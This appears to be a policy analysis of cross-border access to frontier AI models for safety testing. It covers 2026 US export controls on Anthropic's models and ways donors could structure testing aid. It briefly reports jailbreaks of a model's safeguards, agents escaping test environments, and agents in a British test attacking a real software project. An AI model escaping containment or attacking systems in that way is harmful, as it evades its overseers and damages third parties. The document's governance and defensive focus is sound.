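In April, Britain was well ahead of its neighbours in access to Mythos Preview. The UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) reported the institute's findings about the model on 15 April. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe about it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test anything.

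Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU AI Act, gave a legal explanation for this: Anthropic had not placed Mythos Preview on the European market, so the Act's obligations did not yet apply to it. Her explanation is somewhat doubtful, because the EU's guidelines also treat a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service the company provides in Europe.

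The Decoder emphasizes staff more. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 people, but its rigid pay scales made it hard to attract the kind of researchers Britain had hired. If that is right, money buys access indirectly, by paying for testers whom developers want to work with. This is plausible, but one comparison cannot separate the effect of the quality of Britain's testers from that of its close ties to American intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, objected that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risk.

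### The American order of June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its trusted partners on Tuesday 9 June. In the weeks before, the US government, Britain's institute and several private groups had tried to break Fable's safeguards, but none found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login.

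The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

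*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a certain export. It relied on a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology, and cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries that includes China and Russia. But on its terms the order covered every foreign national, including the British testers who had just helped check Fable 5.

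It is doubtful that using a model on someone else's server counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export only if it "releases" the technology. A Fable user gets answers to prompts but never sees the weights or the source code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

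The government's best reply is that access gradually gives the technology away through *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. But engineers can also reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, and giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as an export under the rules. Handing over a model's weights probably would count as a release. The American government's legal position therefore looks weakest for the kind of access foreign testers usually have. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and members of Congress questioned its legal basis in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

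Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no guaranteed say in an order that cut off all of them.

The department eased the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The permission covered their foreign employees, according to the text in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A British engineer at an approved American firm could therefore use the model, but a British official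 could not get it through the list. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

Foreign access to Mythos 5 did not return automatically. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners. ENISA got the model only in September, as an EU spokesman confirmed in The New Indian Express article *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then, Mythos 5.1 had replaced it.

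The settlement also tied Anthropic more closely to the US government. In its announcement, the company promised US agencies expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with computing power and staff to help with testing. The announcement included no matching promise to any other government. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, and Spencer Fane notes that the department set no criteria for doing so and offered companies no hearing or appeal.

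### Mythos 5.1 and the request to test at home first

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. For the first time, Britain's institute did not help test an Anthropic model before its release. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* quotes that part of the letter. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. Byrne had separately reproached the institute on 7 September,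 in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), for taking almost two months to respond to a request to meet the committee.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official gave as reasons that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

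The policy as described gives American testers access first but does not exclude British ones, which is consistent with the institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra. It does not show who kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible, which suggests that the company was waiting for approval. The company gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

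In this case, a request is only slightly weaker than an order. The president's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the scheme.

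### What changed from October

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before their release. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for this, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought ministers and company heads together (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

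The announcement left much unsettled, although the press called it a reversal of American policy. Narayan named only one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its maker, Google, was not one of the two companies in the September reports. Narayan did not say whether the institute now had Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

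The institute's later work supports the announcement in OpenAI's case. It tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards turned off, which the public cannot get. But the results came out after the model's release, so they do not show whether the testers had the model beforehand.

The EU has been seeking access through law. Since 2 August its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrections, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August and may run an evaluation if the answers are inadequate, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

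A legal power is more dependable than goodwill, but the AI Act's may not cover the tests that matter most, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that when AI agents broke out of American companies' tests in the summer, experts thought the Act did not apply, while a Commission official argued that it could if an escape affected the European market. The power is therefore clearest for models that Europeans can already use. Washington could also forbid what Brussels demands, and a company caught between the two might keep its best model out of Europe.

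### The case for testing at home first

The White House wants time to secure American systems before anyone abroad gets a new model. This makes sense for a model that finds previously unknown flaws, because every organisation with access can find the same flaws, and repairs take time and should start while few have the model.

This argument is much stronger for restricted models like Mythos 5.1 than for public ones like Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. Criminals can use a model once it is on general sale, so keeping it from British testers in the weeks before launch gives the United States little protection and loses a chance to find faults in time.

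The second argument concerns leaks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in the June letter that the department had assessed "diversion risks", meaning the danger that a model ends up with someone who should not have it. Each additional holder increases that danger, but the increase can be small. If each of 100 approved organisations had an independent 1% chance a year of letting someone misuse its access, the chance of at least one misuse would be 63.4%. Adding a British institute with the same 1% chance would raise it to 63.8%. The US government can more easily supervise and prosecute American organisations, which is a fair reason to treat them differently. The July accident, in which agents in a British test of Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, is also some reason for US caution, although American companies had similar accidents.

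The length of the American head start matters as much as the principle of granting one. Suppose a developer shares a model 30 days before release, and American agencies have sole access for the first ten. British testers still have 20 days to find faults, and the developer has time to fix some of them. If the American agencies have sole access for all 30 days, British testers can't start until release day, when everyone else gets the model too.

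### The case against

British ministers and officials answer that the risks cross borders. Repairs made in Washington to widely used software also protect British users, but they don't protect systems that only Britain has. According to Narayan, two pilot projects using frontier AI found more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in British government systems. Late access to the next model could leave weaknesses like these unfixed for longer, and American agencies share information with some of the ministries concerned. Axios reported that the June shutdown had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

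An independent second opinion in the first days of the June order might have shortened an outage that lasted more than two weeks. The government thought a jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify cutting off access worldwide, while Anthropic thought it was trivial. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest, and the US testing center belongs to the department that issued the order. Britain's institute knew Fable 5's safeguards and had neither conflict of interest, though it depends on Anthropic's goodwill. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US center later agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

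A third objection is that partners will turn to other suppliers. The University of Oxford reports that Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme there, argues that Parliament should ask whether Britain has reliable, sovereign access to the most advanced AI. Four days after the June order, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That is almost 27 times the institute's planned yearly budget, but hardly enough to match the leading American companies.

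Evidence that American restrictions are driving partners away is thin so far. The German search engine Ecosia, sometimes mentioned in this context, replaced OpenAI's models with the French company Mistral's in May, before the June order, and moved in October to open models that include Chinese ones. Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială* reports that Ecosia's chief executive complained of Mistral's poor performance and server problems, and that the company said the switch had roughly halved its costs. The case shows that customers can change supplier within months, but nothing in it suggests that the export controls were the reason.

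### An institute without special access

Even a well-staffed, donor-funded institute may be able to study only open-weight models and those on public sale if no American developer will give its country early access or a model with its safeguards off. The EU's Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, is already testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure servers without having negotiated special access with their developers, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026). ENISA, which has access to restricted American models, is testing several Chinese ones too. It is also checking how well Mistral's models find, repair and exploit software flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026).

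On open-weight models, such an institute could do nearly everything the British one does. It could remove a model's refusals itself and measure what the model can do, instead of asking the developer for a version without safeguards. For a bank in Nairobi, a good assessment of how criminals could use this year's free Chinese models to attack its network may be more useful than early news of an American model that few criminals can get.

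Even with only public access to closed models, the institute could try to break their safeguards in the languages of its own country and report what worked. Anthropic has opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, so a foreign tester can report a finding to the people who can fix it without having a special relationship with the company.

The institute could also judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work they need and how easily someone could find them. Judging the first mostly requires a comparison with other models. In June the crucial comparison used models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic described as less capable than Fable 5. Those models stayed available when Fable 5 did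 not, so an institute with no special access could have run the comparison if someone had sent it the Amazon report.

An institute without access to restricted models could not have warned anyone about Mythos Preview in April. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, as the British institute estimates, an institute without this access would measure each new level of ability about that much later. It would have to rely on the developer's claims about what the restricted version can do, or on a government that had tested it. Its results on public models would also be harder to reproduce, since developers can change their filters at any time.

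Even public access to a model can end. An institute halfway through testing Fable 5 on 12 June would have lost access to the model within hours, but it could have kept using any open-weight models on its own servers.

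## How assistance can be designed to limit misuse

A donor can choose which foreign testers to help, what to give them, in what form and on what conditions. Most of the published advice concerns only one kind of assistance, information.

### Thurnherr's three tiers of information

Thurnherr proposes a way to decide what the British and American institutes should share with the Network. The institutes would first ask whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, add to other institutes' capacity or bring views of the risks closer together. If so, they would ask whether the information could include a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

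- If the answer to both is no, they share it with the whole Network by default.
- If at least one answer is unclear and neither is yes, they decide case by case.
- If either answer is yes, they withhold it from the Network for now, though they may still share it with a trusted ally.

| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Lessons on setting up an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; test software such as Inspect; definitions of an AI incident |
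| "Gray area": decide case by case | Early research results; detailed evaluation methods; test results for models already released; risk estimates and forecasts of AI abilities |
| "High trust": withhold from the Network | Access to unreleased models; test results before release; model weights and training secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Detailed evaluation methods fit poorly in the grey area. Thurnherr accepts that leaked methods could help criminals draw dangerous abilities out of a model, so a technique for defeating safeguards should arguably get a clear yes and stay out of the Network. A technique for grading Swahili answers should get a clear no. Thurnherr wants later work to split the categories more finely, which would probably help most with evaluation methods.

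Canada's institute is more willing to share such techniques. Its guidance, published by ISED in 2026, distinguishes between sharing with the public, with trusted actors such as governments, and with the model's developer. It includes the Network's members among the parties that could use a secure channel to receive methods for defeating safeguards. The guidance would allow datasets on weapons or hacking to be shared only after careful vetting, and only with recipients who need them for a legitimate purpose. Need is a better test than membership, because even a trustworthy Kenyan tester who works on fraud has no use for a prompt that gets anthrax recipes out of a chatbot.

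The tiers cover information, but not money, people or machines. Funding a salary would pass both of Thurnherr's checks for harm, because a salary contains no company secrets and cannot leak, but it could free up money for a ministry's hackers. The scheme also treats the Network as one recipient, although its ten members differ greatly in security and experience.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests sorting the Network's members into three tiers. Core members, with established institutes and strong cybersecurity, would see everything the Network shares. Associate members, with newer efforts or weaker security, would see selected material, and observers would join particular projects. Methods for testing national security risks would go only to institutes whose countries already share intelligence. The paper advises against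 giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, partly because companies prefer to deal with governments one at a time and the Network cannot enforce its rules. The drawback of tiers is that the countries with the fewest testers would get the least help, unless someone paid for them to catch up.

### Comparing the forms of aid

| Form of aid | What the partner gains | Risk of leaks or misuse | What the donor can take back |
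|---|---|---|---|
| Open software, such as Inspect and Moonshot | A quick start on standard tests | Almost none beyond what exists already | Nothing |
| Training courses | Staff who can run and interpret tests | Low for question sets, high for defeating safeguards | Nothing |
| Secondments | Tacit knowledge | Visitors may see more than the host intended | Future access, but not what people have learned |
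| Grants for local-language tests | Tests of local frauds and services | Low | Money not yet paid |
| Pooled funds | Steadier money from several donors | The same as for whatever the fund pays for | Money not yet paid, if the other donors agree |
| Hosted testing | Results on models it cannot hold itself | Low for the model, higher for its answers | Access, within minutes |

CSIS suggested researcher exchanges as an early step for the Network because they are fairly cheap. The American and British institutes' April 2024 agreement already provided for "expert talent transfers", according to the AI Security Institute. After the British tests of Mythos Preview, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many countries were extremely interested in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

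The direction of a secondment affects its risk. A Kenyan tester seconded to London for a year may overhear a good deal about the red team's methods. If a British tester goes to Nairobi instead, they can choose what to teach and will notice if the trainees start working for the security ministry. Sending one person would take up to 1% of the British institute's technical staff and, below the senior level, cost at most £145,000 in salary. The trainees in Nairobi would still miss some of what people learn by working in a large team.

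Grants for local-language tests give donors the best combination of usefulness and low risk, because most of the knowledge they produce concerns local frauds and services and how people describe them. A leaked set of Swahili questions about loan scams might give a fraudster a few ideas, but far fewer than a working method for defeating safeguards would.

A pooled fund could pay the costs of members that cannot afford to take part in joint work. Adan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary contributions and perhaps later setting them by a formula based on national income. They would accept money from companies and foundations only with stronger transparency rules. Canada's C$1 million for Britain's Alignment Project is a small precedent, though it funds research rather than new testers.

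Pooling money reduces the harm from losing a donor but doesn't eliminate it. USAID supplied about a third of the Network's $11 million for research on synthetic content, and a fund that lost a third of its income would still have to lay off staff. Deciding who controls the fund is also difficult. CSIS wants members that contribute more to have more say in the Network, but in a fund for poorer members, that rule would let the United States and Britain decide what Kenya tests. Donors could instead keep a veto over dangerous material and let recipients choose what to test.

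### Sending the test to the model

In hosted testing, the model stays under its owner's security, and the partner sends its tests or staff there. The simplest version is to send questions through the developer's ordinary service, but the developer then sees the questions, which may end up in the training data. *Position* (2025) points out that many proposals for secure testing protect only the developer. One required the model's owner to read and approve all of the evaluator's code.

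A *secure enclave* can protect both sides. It is a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which outsiders can check. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from Singapore's institute about content harmful in Singapore. The procedure has five steps:

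1. One side rents the enclave and starts it. This gives that side the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint against the software it expects.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
4. Both upload the real material. Either can black out secret parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
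5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

Singapore's testers evaluated a Google DeepMind model without seeing its weights, and Google DeepMind did not see their prompts or the model's answers. This account comes from *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published by OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the test. The test was a large advance on OpenMined's 2024 trial with Britain's institute and Anthropic, in which neither side had a secret to protect because the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five biology questions from a public dataset. That trial ran in under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

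The new pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. An enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against the user. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the fingerprint, and some of its code could not be inspected because rewriting it would have taken too long. The model also fitted on a single processor, whereas the largest models need many connected machines. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the staff time for legal agreements and code review, which a small institute may find hard to spare.

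Even with an enclave, anyone who receives answers from a model with its safeguards off could learn how to make anthrax. The two sides can agree to release only summary scores, but then no human can catch a faulty judge, like the one that misclassified a Swahili refusal. As a compromise, one vetted person could read a sample of the answers on the host's premises. The tester also has to tell the developer which prompts worked so that the developer can fix the model.

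An enclave suits fixed lists of questions much better than open-ended attacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American center found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought attackers could not exploit them. After more probing, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. If both sides had needed to approve each new piece of code, the testers might have stopped at their first, mistaken conclusion.

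### Sending the tester to the model

Two AI companies have recently let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

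Anthropic also set rules to limit leaks and conflicts of interest. The six METR researchers work separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Evaluators must not own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. METR is the only organisation with this much access. Organisations on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

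OpenAI followed in November with four organisations and tighter limits. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

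Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen them.

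None of these evaluators works for a foreign government, but a donor could fund a similar visit. A Kenyan tester might spend three months at a developer, try to break a new model's safeguards in Swahili on the company's machines, and go home with a report. The model would stay on those machines, but the tester would remember what worked, and most of the equipment and experience would remain in California. A visit would not remove the political risk either. The American order of June 2026 covered foreigners inside the United States, so a visiting Kenyan would have lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

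### Conditions and what they cost

A donor can require a testing team to stay separate from military and intelligence work, but the team would then lose expertise about real attacks. Britain's own institute would fail a strict version of this rule because of its ties to GCHQ. A donor that insists on complete separation abroad while funding a mixed institute at home will sound hypocritical. A narrower rule would ban the team from supporting hacking or surveillance and require it to report serious flaws to the developer promptly. This rule would be easier to accept but harder to enforce.

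A security review needs a full description of the project and reviewers who can reject it. American reviewers of nuclear aid mostly saw little more than project titles. For AI training, reviewers would need the syllabus, the list of tools and the names of the trainees. If two reviewers cost $400,000 a year, that is 4% of a $10 million grant but 80% of a $500,000 one. A donor could reduce the cost by sharing reviewers among several small grants and exempting projects that use only open software and harmless questions.

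Audits need to be a condition of payment from the start, because a donor that asks for records only after an accident may never get them. But audits are intrusive, and a foreign government could use the logs of a test on a Kenyan bank to break into the bank. The donor and recipient could agree that auditors see which models and tools the team used, but that only a neutral auditor sees the results.

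In a staged release, a donor shares the least sensitive material first and adds more as the partner shows that it can protect what it already has. The drawback is that the partner gets access late. Anthropic released three Mythos models in five months, so a partner on a year's probation would always be studying old ones. Open-weight models are also close behind in hacking ability, so some restrictions will soon protect very little. Donors should review the restrictions every few months and drop those that no longer serve a purpose.

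*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists access that outlasts the work among seven security risks of outside testing. It recommends time limits and *least privilege*, which means giving testers no more access than their task requires. For example, a tester who needs only a model's answers should not get its weights. The framework covers private evaluators rather than government regulators, and Google supported the project, but both principles are standard in computer security. Time limits work badly for salaries, however, because ending a tester's pay as soon as a test ends leaves someone who knows how to defeat safeguards looking for a new job.

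All these conditions may drive partners towards donors that ask for less, such as China. They can also make partners dependent on donors. A partner that does all its serious testing on hosted models can lose that ability within hours if the donor cuts off access, so the control that reassures the donor also worries the recipient.

I think the objection is strong against conditions on everything, but weak if they cover only the few most dangerous items. A partner that refuses an audit of jailbreak methods can still use Inspect and test open-weight models, so it has less reason to leave altogether. The donor could also bind itself, for instance by promising 90 days' notice before ending routine access. A donor that cannot promise this should say so and help the partner build enough capacity on open-weight models to continue alone.

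### When a grant breaks even

A simple calculation shows how small a risk of misuse can outweigh the benefit of a grant. In the earlier two-tester example, a second tester was worth $60 million a year to the leading state when shared blind spots caused half of all misses. If a grant of $10 million a year pays for that tester, the donor gains $50 million. Now suppose that one serious misuse of the skills or tools would cost the donor $20 billion. The grant breaks even when it raises the yearly chance of misuse by

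($60 million − $10 million) / $20 billion = 0.25 percentage points.

Any larger increase makes the grant a bad bargain, even if the testers are excellent.

The donor can then compare versions of the grant. Suppose the full version, which includes methods for defeating safeguards, raises the yearly chance of misuse by 0.3 percentage points. A second version adds conditions that cost $2 million and halve that increase. A third pays only for low-risk parts, such as local-language tests and hosted question sets, and provides half the benefit.

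| | Full grant | Full grant with conditions | Low-risk parts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of the testing | $60m | $60m | $30m |
| Yearly cost | $10m | $12m | $6m |
| Rise in the yearly chance of misuse | 0.30 points | 0.15 points | 0.02 points |
| Expected yearly loss from misuse | $60m | $30m | $4m |
| Net yearly value | −$10m | $18m | $20m |

With these numbers, the donor loses money on the full grant without conditions and gains from either of the other options. The low-risk version breaks even if it raises the chance of misuse by 0.12 points, and its assumed risk is only a sixth of that. Its threshold is lower than the full grant's because it is worth less. The full grant without conditions would be better than the low-risk version only if it raised the chance of misuse by less than 0.15 points.

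Nobody can measure such small probabilities. An increase of 0.25 percentage points a year means one extra misuse every 400 years on average. If donors made 20 such grants and each lasted 20 years, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them would lead to misuse, so even a record with no misuse would prove little. Estimates would have to come from experts' judgement, and experts could easily differ by a factor of ten.

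The other inputs are just as uncertain. The break-even point would fall to 0.025 percentage points if misuse cost $200 billion, as a successful biological attack might, and rise to 2.5 points if it cost $2 billion. If an uncaught flaw cost $1 billion instead of the assumed $10 billion, the second tester would be worth only $6 million, and the grant would lose $4 million a year even without misuse. The donor should also count only the harm the grant adds. The calculation excludes harm to other countries, which a donor with any concern for them should include.

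The calculation is more useful for comparing versions of a grant than for deciding whether to give one. A donor can be fairly confident that removing jailbreak training reduces the risk more than removing Swahili fraud tests, even if it has no idea how large either risk is.

### Four recipients

*A close ally with its own institute*, such as Britain, needs little money. The most useful help is early access to models, including versions run on the developer's servers with safeguards off, and the exchange of detailed methods. Thurnherr's scheme allows this between trusted allies even where it rules out sharing with the Network. Each institute should finish its own tests before the two compare results, so that they don't develop the same blind spots. After the British accident of July 2026, it would be reasonable to require live monitoring of dangerous tests and no open route to the internet,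 for both American and British testers. In return, the United States could state in writing how long its own agencies will have exclusive access to each new model.

*A Network member with few specialists*, such as Kenya, needs salaries and experience more than access to secret models. A donor could combine free software with a small team that tests local services and frauds, and lend it an experienced tester for the first year. If the team cost $500,000 a year, the donor might pay all of it for two years, then 75%, 50% and 25%, for a total of $1.75 million over five years. The government would gradually take over the rest, which makes the team less likely to collapse suddenly. CSIS proposes that prospective members show minimum expertise before joining the Network. For aid, that standard makes more sense as a fifth-year goal than as an entry requirement. The donor can keep its conditions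 light because a team without jailbreak methods or dangerous datasets has little to leak. Hosted tests can follow once the team has the staff to review the code.

*A partner with an offensive cyber programme* is a harder case. Having such a programme should not by itself disqualify a partner, since the United States and Britain both have one. It matters more whom the programme attacks and whether the testers would be separate from it. A government with skilled hackers would learn little from a basic course, but it could immediately use a model with its safeguards removed. The donor could help a civilian regulator test public-service chatbots, help set up an office for AI incidents, and warn the government about flaws in its own systems. Equipment and staff time are safer to give than cash. For hacking tests, the donor should host the model and return only summary scores. If the government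 has used spyware against journalists or opponents, a university or regional institute would be a better recipient.

A rival, such as China for the United States, should get no grants or access to restricted models, but some cooperation can still benefit both countries. They could agree on what counts as an AI incident, warn each other about ways that tests can give misleading results, and work on methods for checking each other's claims. Bucknall and colleagues offer the Open Skies Treaty as a model. It let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory with approved sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance what the other could see. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest publishing the code for shared AI tools and paying rewards to anyone who finds a backdoor.

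Secure enclaves may be less useful between rivals than they first appear. A Chinese tester would have to trust American chip makers and, in an arrangement like Singapore's, an American cloud company not to collude, and Washington could pressure both. Exchanges between scientists are easier to arrange. In the data that Bucknall and colleagues use, China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Adan and colleagues suggest inviting bodies such as the Shanghai AI Lab to observe particular Network projects. A time-limited project would let both sides find out whether they can work together before either shares anything sensitive.
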